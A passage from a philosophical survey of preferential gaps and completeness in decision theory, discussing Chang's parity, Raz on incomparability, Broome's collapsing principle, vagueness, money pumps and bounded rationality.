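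Regan could accept this and still insist that people are ignorant about careers, on which nobody has the same authority. So Chang also describes an appointments committee comparing the written work of two philosophers. The members read everything, consult experts and argue at length, then conclude that neither candidate has shown more talent. Because they compared the work carefully, they have evidence that neither is better, rather than just no evidence that one is. Regan has to say that such committees are always wrong, and Chang thinks he must then explain why careful people make this mistake so regularly.

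Even a careful committee can be wrong, so its verdict is far from proof. But Chang argues that decisions don't require proof. Someone on the way to work can be certain enough that the kitchen lights are off to make going back unreasonable, but the same confidence wouldn't be enough if they were wondering whether they had left a baby in the car. Similarly, a person can sometimes be certain enough that neither of two careers is better and that the two are not equal.

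Chang has another version of the argument, which avoids Regan's objection because it doesn't depend on judging any particular pair correctly. She varies the salary of a legal career from so low that the career is worse than a philosophical one to so high that it is better. She assumes that a single dollar can never take the legal career from worse to better, so at some salary in between it is neither. The two careers can't be exactly equal at that salary either, because then fifty cents more would make the legal career better and fifty cents less would make it worse, and a single dollar would take it from worse to better. However, the assumption about single dollars resembles the ones that lead to paradoxes with vague words such as "heap", and John Broome and others explain the whole pattern as vagueness.

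### Completeness against transitivity

Raleigh objects that the same argument can be used against transitivity. Suppose we keep the first three premises but assume completeness instead of transitivity. Since the agent prefers neither C nor L, completeness implies that it is indifferent between them. It also prefers L+ to L but doesn't prefer L+ to C, so transitivity fails. The premises show only that an agent with these attitudes can't satisfy both axioms, so they don't support one version of the argument over the other.

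Raleigh therefore calls the argument a red herring. To use it against completeness, one needs an independent reason to trust transitivity more than completeness, and Raleigh thinks such reasons are hard to find. Money-pump arguments for transitivity generally assume completeness, so they can't establish which axiom to give up. Some philosophers also reject transitivity on other grounds. Larry Temkin, for example, has argued that an option's value may depend on what one compares it with. One can also keep both axioms by agreeing with Regan that a fully rational agent wouldn't have these attitudes.

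Michael Messerli and Kevin Reuter presented people with hard comparisons of this kind. Chang cites their work as evidence that people do make the judgements in the premises, while Raleigh takes it to suggest that most people would violate transitivity.

Raleigh is right about what the argument can prove by itself, but the reverse argument is little help to most defenders of completeness. Expected utility theory needs both axioms, so anyone who wants to keep the theory has to reject one of the premises. Giving up transitivity would also save completeness, but only by allowing a strange kind of "indifference" that survives a raise just as a gap does. It isn't clear what would be gained by refusing to call this a gap. Raleigh has a weak intuition that transitivity is more central to rational choice, but he denies that the small-improvement argument supports it.

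### Raz on reasons and the will

Joseph Raz holds that the gap lies in the values themselves, so the two jobs would remain incomparable however much one thought about them. Andersson and Herlitz quote his test in *Value Incommensurability*: one option can improve without becoming better than the other. Raz called this the mark of incommensurability, a word he used interchangeably with "incomparability".

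Raz thought that refusing to compare could be part of what makes some things valuable. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them money to leave their husband or wife for a month. Raz thought that people who see such companionship as exchangeable for money are not capable of it. He rejected the explanation that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who ever gave up company for pay would be acting against reason. Chang objects that Raz's view makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. The example also covers only a few special goods, and it gives no reason to refuse to compare two jobs.

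Raz (1999), in *Incommensurability and agency*, argues that incomparable values lead to incomparable reasons. If neither of two jobs is better and they aren't equally good, the agent's reasons for taking one are not stronger than, weaker than or equal to the reasons for taking the other. Raz regards this as the normal human situation. Times Higher Education's *Charity or char* illustrates the idea with someone who gets a small pay rise and could either give more to charity or hire a cleaner. Both options can be rationally "eligible", meaning that neither would be a mistake, and the person then has to decide between them, using a capacity Raz calls the will.

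Regan replied that such a decision would make no sense to the person making it. If an agent has no more reason to take the clarinettist's job than the lawyer's, he argued, then taking it is something that happens to the agent rather than something the agent does. Raz answered that the agent does have a reason to take the job, which is whatever is good about a life in music, and lacks only a reason to choose music *over law*. In his view, the will explains the rest, often together with what the agent happens to want.

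In *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?*, Elson reconstructs Raz as arguing that only desires could close most of these gaps, and that they fail to do so because wanting something is not a reason to have it. Chang thinks this creates a problem for Raz. Suppose that a pear and a banana are incomparable as desserts, and that the agent takes the pear because it wants the pear. If the want is relevant, the agent should have counted it from the start, and the pear was better all along. If the want isn't relevant, choosing on the basis of it replaces the original question with a different one.

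Bridges (2023), in *Beyond 'Rationalism'*, offers a solution that doesn't rely on wants. Someone who drives into town to get a haircut can explain the trip by mentioning the haircut. They may also be able to say why they didn't take the train, but that answers a further question, and the first explanation can be complete without it. Explanations fill particular gaps in someone's understanding, and there may be nothing to say about why the agent chose one option rather than another. Bridges thinks that Regan's side and Raz both wrongly assumed there must be something to say.

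Regan's objection also proves too much, because it applies equally to options of exactly the same value. A shopper facing a row of identical tins of beans has no reason to take one rather than another, but taking one is still an intelligible action. Arbitrariness therefore can't be what is wrong with choosing between law and music.

### Levi on unresolved conflict

The philosopher Isaac Levi attributed the gap to the agent's unresolved conflict. His agent judges its options by several standards that disagree, and it hasn't worked out how to reconcile them by the time it has to act. Raz holds that law is neither better than music, nor worse, nor equal to it. On Chang's description of views like Levi's, however, the agent may still treat each of these relations as possible.

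This leads to a stricter rule for choosing than Sen's, which allows any maximal option. Levi requires an option to be best by at least one of the conflicting standards. If the standards are pay and meaning, the lawyer's job passes because it pays best and the clarinettist's because it is the most meaningful. The teaching job scores 5.9 on both standards but ranks second on each, so it fails Levi's rule, although Sen's allows it. Levi thought it unjustified to choose an option that is second worst in every relevant respect.

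The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions this verdict when the compromise is only slightly worse than the best option in each respect. Imagine a job that scores 7.9 on both pay and meaning. It comes second to the lawyer's job on pay and to the clarinettist's on meaning, each by a tenth of a point, and most people would think it much the best of the three. Levi's rule excludes it if pay alone and meaning alone are the only standards. If the agent's standards also include ways of weighing the two together, the new job passes easily, while the original teaching job still fails at every weight. The rule is therefore much more plausible when the conflict is between different weightings than between single values.

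Levi's account also affects the dispute about ignorance. If the agent's standards are attempts to find out what is really valuable, Regan can say that one of them is right and the agent doesn't know which. But if the standards express what the agent cares about, there may be no fact for it to be ignorant of until it resolves the conflict.

### Chang's chaining argument

Chang agrees with Raz that neither career is better and that they aren't equally good, but denies that they are incomparable. They are "on a par", which Chang regards as a fourth way for two things to compare. The argument for this starts from Mozart and Michelangelo, on the assumption that neither was more creative and that they weren't equally creative either:

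1. Imagine a series of sculptors that begins with Michelangelo, each slightly worse than the last in one respect and otherwise the same. The series ends with a very bad sculptor, whom Chang calls Talentlessi.
2. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because Mozart is clearly more creative.
3. If two very different things are comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect can't make them incomparable.
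4. So Mozart is comparable with the sculptor just above Talentlessi, and with the next one, and so on up to Michelangelo.

Mozart and Michelangelo are then comparable although none of the three usual relations holds between them, so some fourth relation must.

Chang limits the third step to cases where a strength in one respect can make up for a weakness in another. To see why, suppose nobody can weigh one person's well-being against another's, and that one outcome is better than another only if someone gains and nobody loses. An outcome that gives two people 10 and 9 is then incomparable with one that gives them 9 and 10. But raising the 9 in the second outcome to 10 makes it better than the first, so a small change turns incomparable outcomes into comparable ones. Chang accepts that the outcomes in such cases are incomparable.

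Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that the third step seems true only because "comparable" is vague, just as the vagueness of "heap" makes it seem that removing one grain can never turn a heap into something else. Chang had anticipated this objection and suggested that comparability, unlike vague properties, doesn't come in degrees.

The jobs example raises a separate doubt. If the lawyer's pay starts very low and rises, the agent stops preferring the clarinet at about 5.7. Raz would say that a tiny raise at that point makes the jobs incomparable, which Chang finds incredible. But on Chang's view, the same raise takes the lawyer's job from worse than the clarinet to on a par with it. Unless the boundary is blurred, some small raise must change how the jobs compare, and it isn't obvious why that should be harder to believe on Raz's view than on Chang's.

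### What parity adds

Even if the chaining argument fails, parity might still be a coherent idea. Chang explains it by asking what kind of difference in value there is between two things:

| Relation | Does the difference favour one option? | Is the size of the difference zero? |
|---|---|---|
| One is better | yes | no |
| Equally good | no | yes |
| On a par | no | no |

Lemon sorbet and apple pie can both be delicious without either being tastier. They still differ as pleasures, because one is cold and tart and the other is warm and sweet. Chang suggests that things are on a par when they are very different in kind but similar in overall value, like an original but undeveloped essay and a solid but derivative one that both deserve a B.

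If two jobs are on a par, neither is at least as good as the other, so an agent whose preferences matched the jobs' value would have a gap and violate the completeness axiom, just as if the jobs were incomparable. Chang says that preference and indifference don't cover all the attitudes a rational agent can have towards two options.

Parity changes the account of how to choose. Chang thinks that reason can justify a choice only if the options are comparable. Between incomparable options, an agent can only "plump" for one, and plumping is not an exercise of rationality. Sen would disagree, because he thinks a choice is justified if no available option is better. Chang replies that an option can be "not worse" either because a comparison showed this or because no comparison was possible, and that only the first can justify a choice.

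Chang thinks that when options are on a par, an agent can commit to something about one option, such as the financial security of a career in law, instead of just picking one. The commitment gives them a new reason to choose that option. Their other reasons limit this power, so they can't create a reason for murder by committing to it. They may instead "drift" into a career because it is easiest or will please their parents, which is also rational. *What is it to be a Rational Agent?* (Chang 2021) goes further and treats creating reasons as a central activity of rational agents.

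On this account, the gap lies in the reasons the agent finds before it chooses, and the agent may close it by an act of will. That would answer the complaint that its choice is arbitrary, since an agent that has committed to music has more reason to choose music. But this answer depends on the large assumption that agents can create reasons by an act of will. A promise creates a reason by changing the facts, since there is now a promise where there wasn't one before. Elson finds it much less clear that an agent could have more reason to become a lawyer just by willing it.

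Chang argues for this power partly on the grounds that people keep deliberating after they have concluded that neither option is better, and that this seems reasonable. If they were only looking for reasons that already existed, they would be wasting their time, so perhaps they are creating new ones. Elson's simpler explanation is that deliberation, like any other activity, has drawbacks and benefits. He once kept comparing travel insurance after finding what seemed to be the best policy, because he valued the reassurance. Nobody should agonise over two bunches of bananas, one bigger and one riper, even if neither is better. Whether it is worth thinking further seems to depend more on the stakes than on whether the options are on a par.

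Commitments also differ from the plans that resolute choosers follow to avoid money pumps, because Chang allows an agent to abandon a commitment the next moment if it can no longer stand behind it. An agent that commits to music has a reason to refuse L−, the lawyer's job with slightly less pay, but it can still change its mind and take L−. The philosopher Anders Herlitz has argued that accounts like Chang's, in which a second kind of reason applies when the first doesn't settle the choice, still leave agents open to money pumps unless one adds further conditions.

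### From values to preferences

Suppose that law and music are incomparable, or on a par. What an agent may prefer then depends on how preferences should relate to value. If a preference is a judgement that one option is better, and indifference is a judgement that the two are equally good, then an agent that preferred either job or was indifferent would be making a false judgement, so a gap is the only correct attitude.

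The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz connects value and preference more loosely. On his account, one option is better than another when rationality requires everyone to prefer it, and two options are on a par when it is permissible to prefer either one to the other. A musician who prefers the clarinet and a lawyer who prefers law can both be right about the same two jobs, and each could have complete preferences without error. The account also allows preferential gaps, but parity in value doesn't require an agent to have one.

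A defender of completeness could therefore accept everything that Raz or Chang says about value and still hold that each agent ought to settle on one of the permissible rankings. To reject this conclusion, a defender of gaps needs the further premise that preferences should reflect the values of the options and go no further. The example of the two jobs gives this premise some support. An agent that settled on equal weights would have to prefer law after even the smallest raise, while one that gave pay a slightly lower weight would have to reject law even with that raise. Nothing about the jobs supports either policy over the other. This makes the choice of a ranking arbitrary, but an arbitrary choice need not be irrational.

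### Matters of taste

Tastes are different, because an agent's preferences about them don't track any value beyond its own reactions. The agent's judgement more or less settles whether sorbet or pie tastes better to it right now, which is why Chang uses tastes against Regan. If the agent likes the pie more with whipped cream, but still doesn't like it more than the sorbet, there is no hidden ranking that it has missed.

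The positive case for gaps is weaker when preferences are matters of taste. An agent that declines to rank two careers can defend this as respecting the facts about them, but it can't defend declining to rank two desserts that way, because it would get nothing wrong by coming to like one of them more.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gives a different reason for leaving such options unranked. On a free Sunday afternoon, it makes sense to leave room for whims and moods, and ranking all the possible outings would serve no purpose. Chang objects that this applies to only a small range of choices. But many of our tastes concern such choices, and an agent needs no special justification for lacking a ranking that would be of no use.

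More serious choices can also depend on what a person wants. Elson considers what would follow if desires did supply reasons, contrary to Raz's view. Someone choosing a house may want both a short commute and a comfortable place to read, but their desires may not determine how many extra minutes on the train a larger study is worth. Elson treats this as a form of indeterminacy, but his practical advice doesn't depend on that. The person could see a therapist to strengthen one desire or the other without being irrational. They could also leave their desires as they are, especially if therapy would cost more than a settled preference is worth.

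## The view that apparent gaps are vagueness

An agent that can't rank a career in law against one in music may have vague preferences rather than a gap in them. The vagueness would be like that of the word "bald". A man with thinning hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting his hairs wouldn't settle the matter. Similarly, the agent may have one of the three ordinary attitudes (preferring law, preferring music or being indifferent), although it is indeterminate which. Its preferences would then be complete even though it can't rank the two careers.

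On most accounts, vagueness in an agent's preference between two jobs is not ignorance, because there is no hidden fact for the agent to discover. It also differs from a gap, in which it would be determinately false that the agent preferred either job or was indifferent between them.

### Two readings of the same weights

Philosophers often explain vagueness by supervaluation, an approach that Kit Fine developed in 1975. On this approach, a statement is determinately true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise.

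In the jobs example, the agent accepts every weight on pay from 0.3 to 0.7. If the agent has gaps, it prefers one job to another only when the weights agree, as in a multi-utility representation. If its preferences are vague, each weight is an acceptable way of making them precise, and each gives a complete ranking of the clarinettist's job (C), the lawyer's job (L) and the lawyer's job with a raise (L+):

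| Weight on pay | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 0.3 to just below 0.444 | C ≻ L+ ≻ L |
| 0.444 (exactly 4/9) | C ∼ L+ ≻ L |
| between 0.444 and 0.5 | L+ ≻ C ≻ L |
| 0.5 | L+ ≻ C ∼ L |
| above 0.5, up to 0.7 | L+ ≻ L ≻ C |

In every row, the agent prefers C to L, prefers L to C or is indifferent between them. So it is determinate that one of these holds, but indeterminate which, because none holds in every row. The preference for L+ over L is determinate.

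The small-improvement argument then fails because no weight makes two of its premises true together, though neither is determinately false. The first premise, that the agent prefers neither C nor L to the other, is true only at a weight of 0.5. The second, that the agent doesn't prefer L+ to C, is true only at weights of 4/9 or less.

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, suggest why the premises sound right anyway. People say of a balding man that he is "not bald, but he is also not not bald". Taken literally, this is a contradiction, but they mean that he is neither determinately bald nor determinately not bald. Someone who says that neither career is better may likewise mean that neither is determinately better.

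### Broome's collapsing principle

The philosopher John Broome argued in 1997 that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. His argument relies on what he called the collapsing principle, which covers comparatives of every kind, from "redder" to "better":

If it is false that Y is more F than X, and not false that X is more F than Y, then X is more F than Y.

Broome explains in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* that if colour Y is determinately not redder than colour X, but X might count as redder than Y, then X has a higher standing as regards redness. It is hard to see why that advantage wouldn't be enough to make X redder.

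To see how the collapsing principle excludes incomparability, suppose the lawyer's job keeps its score of 4 for meaning while its pay rises. Suppose also that it is incomparable with the clarinettist's job, C, when its pay is between 6 and 13, and that the upper boundary is blurred. At a pay of 14, it is then indeterminate whether the lawyer's job is better than C or incomparable with it. C is not better than the lawyer's job at 14, since it isn't better even at 13. But because it is indeterminate whether the lawyer's job is better, it isn't false that it is. The collapsing principle then implies that the lawyer's job is better, which contradicts the claim that this was indeterminate.

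Any range of incomparability would therefore need sharp boundaries. Broome does not find this credible, because "better" is plainly vague, and he concludes that there is no such range.

### Counterexamples to the principle

Erik Carlson called the principle dubious in *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004). In his example, two philosophers, Alf and Beth, are equally good in every respect that clearly matters, but Alf has greater rhetorical skill. If it is indeterminate whether rhetorical skill makes someone a better philosopher, it is indeterminate whether Alf is better than Beth. Beth is determinately not better than Alf, so the principle implies that Alf is better, even though it is indeterminate whether rhetorical skill counts.

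Broome replied that the example assumes the kind of indeterminacy the principle rules out. Cristian Constantinescu proposed restricting the principle to cases where it is clear which properties matter. Elson, in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, gives a counterexample that avoids both replies. Suppose that one group of men is "settaller" than another if it contains more tall men. Group A has ten tall men, B has ten tall men and one borderline case, and C has eleven tall men. A is not settaller than B, but B might be settaller than A, so the principle implies that B is. So the eleventh man in B must be tall. By the same reasoning, C is settaller than B, so that same man must not be tall.

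Broome has accepted a version of this counterexample in which Elson prefers large countries for holidays and France is borderline large. But he points out that the example depends on a contrived property and contains no incomparability, and he still thinks the principle may hold in common cases. Carlson, and later Andersson and Herlitz, noticed that a weaker principle, on which X need only be more F than Y *or equally F*, would avoid the counterexample and still rule out incomparability. Broome sees no independent reason to believe this weaker principle.

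Dorr and colleagues offer a counterexample with a more ordinary comparative, "heavier". Workers are soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze is not heavier than the statue, but the statue might be heavier than the original bronze, so by the principle the statue is heavier. By the same principle, the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue. The statue would then have to include some of the crown but not all of it, which is absurd. Broome could reply that the vague term here is "the statue" rather than "heavier", but he would need to restrict the principle again.

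### How both could occur

Without the collapsing principle, a range of incomparability can have blurred edges. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, adds vagueness to a formal model of value that already allows for incomparability. The model draws on the idea that an option's value depends on which attitudes towards it are fitting.

In the jobs example, suppose that one job is better than another when it ranks higher on every permissible weight. Weights from 0.3 to 0.7 are determinately permissible, weights below 0.2 or above 0.8 are determinately impermissible, and the rest are borderline. At a given weight, the lawyer's job ranks level with C when its pay is 4 divided by that weight. The lawyer's job is therefore determinately incomparable with C when its pay is between about 5.7 and 13.3, and determinately better when its pay is above 20. Between 13.3 and 20, it is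 indeterminate whether the lawyer's job is better or incomparable.

Dorr and colleagues object to Rabinowicz's account of value on other grounds. For Rabinowicz, one option is at least as good as another if everyone is required either to prefer it or to be indifferent, and it is better only if everyone is required to prefer it. Suppose the permissible weights are exactly those from 0.3 to 0.7 and the lawyer's pay is 13⅓. Someone with a weight of 0.3 is indifferent and everyone else prefers law. The lawyer's job is then at least as good as C, and C is not at least as good as the lawyer's job, but the lawyer's job isn't better because indifference is permissible. Rabinowicz seems willing to accept this, but Dorr and colleagues think it contradicts what "better" means.

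### Broome's later arguments

Broome now relies more on two other arguments, one of which concerns gradation. If all the lawyer's jobs with pay between 6 and 13 are incomparable with C, they all stand in the same relation to it, although a job that pays 13 seems much closer to being better than C than one that pays 6. Vagueness explains this difference, because the lawyer's job beats C only at weights above 0.67 when it pays 6, but at every weight above about 0.31 when it pays 13. Broome admits that the argument is inconclusive. Someone who believes in gaps can also count how many of the agent's weights favour each job, without supposing that one of the weights gives the agent's true ranking.

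The other argument uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student in wartime France. He could stay with his mother, who needed him, or try to reach Britain and join the Free French. In Broome's version, the student has a fairly safe way to travel on the first day but chooses to stay. The next day only a more dangerous route is open, and he takes it. Each choice seems acceptable, but he ends up with the dangerous journey when he could have had the safe one. An agent in the simple money pump follows the same pattern when it trades L for C and then C for L−, the lawyer's job with a dollar less pay.

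Broome considers three ways to explain the student's mistake if the options are incomparable, and finds each too weak. The student dropped his intention to stay, but people may reconsider their intentions. He may have broken a commitment of the kind Chang describes, but he needn't have made one. Even if cyclic preferences are impermissible, as Rabinowicz thinks, the student may have changed his preferences overnight.

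The vagueness view supports a firmer verdict, that at least one of the student's choices was determinately wrong, even though it is indeterminate which. However we make "better" precise, either the safe journey is better than staying, or staying is better than the dangerous journey. The same holds for the two job swaps, since giving up L was a mistake at weights above 0.5 and giving up C was a mistake at weights of 0.5 or below.

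This verdict gives the student little guidance. Broome denies that the student must refuse the dangerous route after turning down the safe one, since he may reasonably regret staying and accept some loss to reverse his choice. Under Gustafsson's precaution rule, an agent makes a mistake by giving up L even if it has a gap between the jobs, so anyone who accepts that rule can say where the student went wrong without appealing to vagueness.

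### Vagueness as the simpler explanation

In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson defends Broome's conclusion without using the collapsing principle. He argues that values are bound to be vague. If giving £5 a month to charity is stingy only when the giver is rich, and "rich" has borderline cases, then "stingy" does too. The rates at which we trade one consideration against another are also vague. There is no exact amount by which a man's hair must thicken to make up for losing fifty hairs, and no exact amount of adventure that makes up for a holiday's higher price.

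This vagueness would produce hard cases whenever two options have different strengths. It would also explain why hard cases disappear when one option's advantage is large enough, and why exact ties are rare. Elson therefore thinks that anyone who also believes in incomparability must show what incomparability explains. Raz had listed vagueness as one source of incomparability, alongside incomplete definitions of how much each criterion contributes to value. Elson treats such incompleteness as vagueness in the exchange rate.

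He accepts that incomparability is coherent. If a sporting contest counted only each athlete's rank in several events, two athletes who won different events might be incomparable. But he points out that real contests award points for each place, so organisers can add up the results. He argues from economy, and agrees that this doesn't rule out incomparability alongside vagueness. He also concedes that neither side has a convincing theory of what goes wrong in sequences like the student's.

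### Whether hard cases are like borderline cases

Chang argues that hard cases and borderline cases call for different responses. Suppose Jack must sort people into "bald" and "not bald" piles in a game. Herbert is a borderline case, so Jack may toss a coin, and if Jill puts Herbert in the other pile, they have no real disagreement. But if they must decide whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, Chang thinks that a coin toss would be out of place, and that they could have a genuine argument if they chose differently.

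Elson replies that they can have that argument only if they disagree about whether the case is hard. If both accept that neither artist was more creative, neither can go on to argue that Mozart was more creative. He also thinks the two games differ in too many ways to make a fair test, since creativity is evaluative and has many more dimensions than baldness.

Elson compares two rules for filling the last place at a university. One applicant has test scores about 5% higher, and the other has done somewhat more volunteering. If the selectors must admit the best candidate, the choice is hard in Chang's sense. If they must admit the candidate with higher scores unless that candidate has done "substantially fewer" hours of volunteering, the case is borderline. Elson thinks the selectors would have to choose arbitrarily under either rule.

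Chang also argues that hard cases feel different from borderline cases. In a borderline case, she says, we are as willing to apply the word as to withhold it, but in a hard case we are inclined to deny that either option is better and not inclined to assert it. Dorr and colleagues answer with a series of careers, each slightly better than the last or hard to compare with it. At each step, we are inclined to deny that the career is good while the previous one isn't. But if we deny this at every step, we can't say that the last career is good and the first isn't. "Good" is clearly vague here, so a one-sided inclination to deny doesn't show that a case isn't vague.

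### The logic of "better"

Dorr and colleagues go further than Broome and argue that comparative words rule out incomparability. According to a principle they call Comparability, if each of two things is at least as F as itself, then one of the two must be at least as F as the other. The first condition excludes meaningless comparisons, such as between the heights of the Eiffel Tower and the square root of two.

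Comparability would explain why we readily accept certain inferences:

- Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's paper is better than Taylor's.
- Alex's holiday was no more enjoyable than Sam's, so Sam's was at least as enjoyable.

If two papers could be incomparable, Taylor's might not be as good as Kyle's even though Kyle's was no better. But when people hear that Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, they infer that Kyle's is better. No one makes this kind of inference about relations that clearly leave some pairs unrelated. For example, no one infers that a computer is part of a carburettor because the carburettor isn't part of the computer.

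An opponent might say that the inferences seem valid only because people who compare two papers take for granted that the papers are comparable. Dorr and colleagues test this with the sentence "Even if Taylor's paper is better than Kyle's, she will only get an A−". Someone who says what would happen if Ryan's Ferrari broke down takes for granted that Ryan has a Ferrari, but someone who says the sentence about the papers doesn't seem to take for granted in the same way that they are comparable.

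Phrases with "and" make this evidence less clear. One book can be more edifying than another but less entertaining, so neither is at least as edifying and entertaining as the other. Yet if someone says that *Alien* isn't as suspenseful and exciting as *Predator*, it seems to follow that *Predator* is more suspenseful and exciting. Dorr and colleagues attribute this to a general habit of hearing "not this and that" as "neither this nor that". Even so, an inference of this form can sound valid even when Comparability doesn't fully explain why.

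Their other main argument starts from a principle they call Strong Monotonicity: if X is F and Y isn't, then X is more F than Y. For instance, a good career is better than one that isn't good. Suppose that for any two clarinet careers whose salaries differ by ten dollars, some law career is incomparable with both. We can then build a long chain from a clarinet career that isn't good to one that is, in which each career is incomparable with the next. Somewhere in the chain, a career that isn't good must be next to one that is. By Strong Monotonicity the good one is better, so the two aren't incomparable after all.

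If the chain breaks where a career becomes "good", it would also have to break where a career becomes "very good", "extremely good" and "one of the best", because the same argument applies to those terms. Dorr and colleagues find these breaks arbitrary, because ten dollars matters no more at those points than anywhere else.

The alternative is to reject Strong Monotonicity. *In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg 2025) answers the arguments based on it and defends the possibility of incomparability. The jobs example shows one way the principle could fail. Suppose a job is good if it scores at least 5.5 at every accepted weight. The teaching job, which scores 5.9 on both pay and meaning, is good. The clarinettist's job isn't, because it scores only 5.2 when the weight on pay is 0.7. But teaching isn't better than the clarinet, which scores 6.8 when the weight is 0.3. "Good"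 would then mean something like "acceptable from every point of view", and a job that excels in one respect could fail that test without being worse than a job that passes. The drawback is that a good job can then be no better than one that isn't good.

### From "better" to "prefers"

Even if Comparability is true of "better", agents might still have gaps in their preferences. In *Consequences of comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021) try to rule out these gaps too. They argue that an agent prefers X to Y exactly when it likes X more than Y. Since "likes more" is a comparative, Comparability implies that anyone with preferences about two options likes one more or likes both equally. All agents would then have complete preferences, whether or not they are rational.

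In support, Dorr and colleagues point out that it sounds incoherent to say that someone likes vanilla more than chocolate but doesn't prefer it. They also note that many languages express preference with a comparative. An Irish speaker who prefers tea to coffee, for example, says that tea "is better with me". Dorr and colleagues suggest that people who think they have a gap are mistaking a preference they can't detect for no preference.

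If this is right, nobody could violate completeness. But the same reasoning implies that nobody can have intransitive preferences, although most decision theorists think that irrational people do. It also implies that everyone has an exact numerical degree of confidence in any proposition they have any confidence in. Someone considering a job at a new orchestra would assign one exact probability to its survival, even if it was indeterminate which one. Dorr and colleagues accept these results, but critics could treat them as reasons to reject the premises.

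The argument doesn't work if a preference is a judgement that one option is better. An agent can judge that either law is better, music is better, or they are equally good, without judging which of these is true. Dorr and colleagues reject this account of preference, partly because someone can prefer vanilla without being sure that it is better.

They are also sceptical of defining preference by choice, but suggest how such a definition could preserve completeness. An agent would prefer X to Y if it was more disposed to choose X when choosing between them. However, an agent could be as disposed to choose C as L, and as disposed to choose C as L+, while being more disposed to choose L+ than L. Its preferences would then be complete but not transitive, which is the difficulty Mandler raised for choice-based accounts.

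### Why the reading matters for money pumps

Gustafsson argues in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) that the usual money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rational preferences may be incomplete. He thinks the argument works if rational preferences must be complete but may be indeterminate.

A simple case shows how completeness could help a trader. Suppose that an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z but doesn't prefer X to Z. Starting with Z, the agent pays a dollar to swap to Y and another dollar to swap to X. The trader then needs the agent to take Z back. If the agent's preferences are complete, it either prefers Z to X or is indifferent between them, so a bonus of a few cents is enough to make it prefer the swap. This works even if the trader doesn't know which attitude the agent has, or if it is indeterminate which one it has. But if the agent has a gap between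 X and Z, it may still have no preference after the trader adds the bonus, and it can keep X. An agent that foresaw all the offers could stop earlier, so a full argument needs a more careful series of offers.

Someone who thinks that hard cases are vague can therefore use money pumps to defend transitivity without first showing that gaps are irrational. That defence of completeness, which Gustafsson gives in *Money-Pump Arguments*, is necessary only for someone who thinks that hard cases may be gaps.

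### Telling vagueness from a gap

A single choice between C and L can't show whether an agent has a gap or vague preferences, since it might take either job in both cases. Asking the agent is not much better. If it says that it prefers neither job and isn't indifferent, it may mean only that it doesn't determinately prefer either one and isn't determinately indifferent. Nielsen and Rigotti let people in their experiment answer "I don't know how I rank them", but that answer fits a gap, vague preferences or a ranking that the person hasn't discovered.

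Adding the teaching job gives a better test, because teaching is not the best of the three jobs at any accepted weight. If the agent's preferences are vague, it is determinately true that it prefers some other job to teaching, so taking the teaching job would be a mistake. An agent with gaps may still take it under Sen's rule, because teaching is maximal. Refusing the teaching job doesn't show that an agent's preferences are vague, however, because an agent with gaps that follows Levi's stricter rule would also refuse it.

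The two kinds of agent can also differ in Gustafsson's four-step money pump. An agent with a gap has to pay a dollar at the first step if it accepts separability and the precaution rule. An agent with vague preferences should refuse on every accepted weight, because it can get whichever of L and C is better on that weight without paying. But this assumes that it will use the same weight throughout. If it might use one weight at the third step and another at the fourth, it can't trust its later choices any more than an agent with a gap can. To be sure of keeping its dollar, it would have to stick to one weight at least until the offers ended.

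## The view that limited minds need not rank everything

An agent that can't rank law against music has at least compared them, but nobody has compared most pairs of options, because there are too many. A thousand options make 499,500 pairs. If jobs differ in 30 yes-or-no features, such as whether they come with a pension, there are about a billion possible jobs and roughly 6 × 10¹⁷ pairs. At one comparison a second, comparing every pair would take about 18 billion years. If the options include lotteries, there are infinitely many pairs.

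Some philosophers think rationality can't require what no finite mind could do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes similar arguments about belief and planning. Christopher Cherniak calculated that even an extremely fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check about 140 independent beliefs for consistency. John Pollock imagined a week of 300 decisions with two options each. This allows about 10⁹⁰ plans, and he concluded that people can't be required to find the best one.

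The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes Jane, an electrician who has never given much thought to becoming a singer or an astronaut. She doesn't prefer either career to the other, but she isn't indifferent, since a $100 bonus for singing wouldn't make her prefer it. Her preferences are incomplete, but it is hard to see what she has done wrong.

### A method instead of a list

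In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson answers by comparing the agent to a calculator, which can work out sums without storing the answers. If a preference is a disposition to rank two options when one compares them, an agent needs only a method for ranking options, not a stored list of rankings. On this view, Jane may already prefer singing if she would rank it higher on comparing the two careers.

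Such a method can take very little computation. An agent that scores each option needs only a thousand scores to rank a thousand options. Even an agent that can only compare options in pairs can sort them with fewer than 9,000 comparisons, because the rest follow by transitivity.

Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti (2008), in *A Million Answers to Twenty Questions*, study an even simpler method, in which an agent works through an ordered checklist. Someone buying a used car might first rule out cars above a certain price, then those without a manual gearbox, then those that aren't sports cars. If none of the remaining cars has the next property on the list, the buyer skips it. Anyone who chooses this way acts as if they had complete and transitive preferences. Twenty properties can sort options into about a million ranks, and 30 would rank all billion jobs, comparing any two in at most 30 steps.

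The counting argument therefore fails against completeness as Gustafsson understands it. The number of pairs doesn't matter if one short method covers them all.

### Whether the method tracks anything

A method can rank every pair of options without reflecting what the agent cares about. Suppose an agent ranks jobs by checking first whether they score above 6 for meaning, and then whether they score above 8.5 for pay. It ranks the clarinettist's job, C, above the better-paid lawyer's job, L+, and L+ above the original lawyer's job, L. If the agent checks pay first, it ranks L+ above C. Both methods respect the agent's preference for L+ over L, but nothing the agent cares about determines which to check first.

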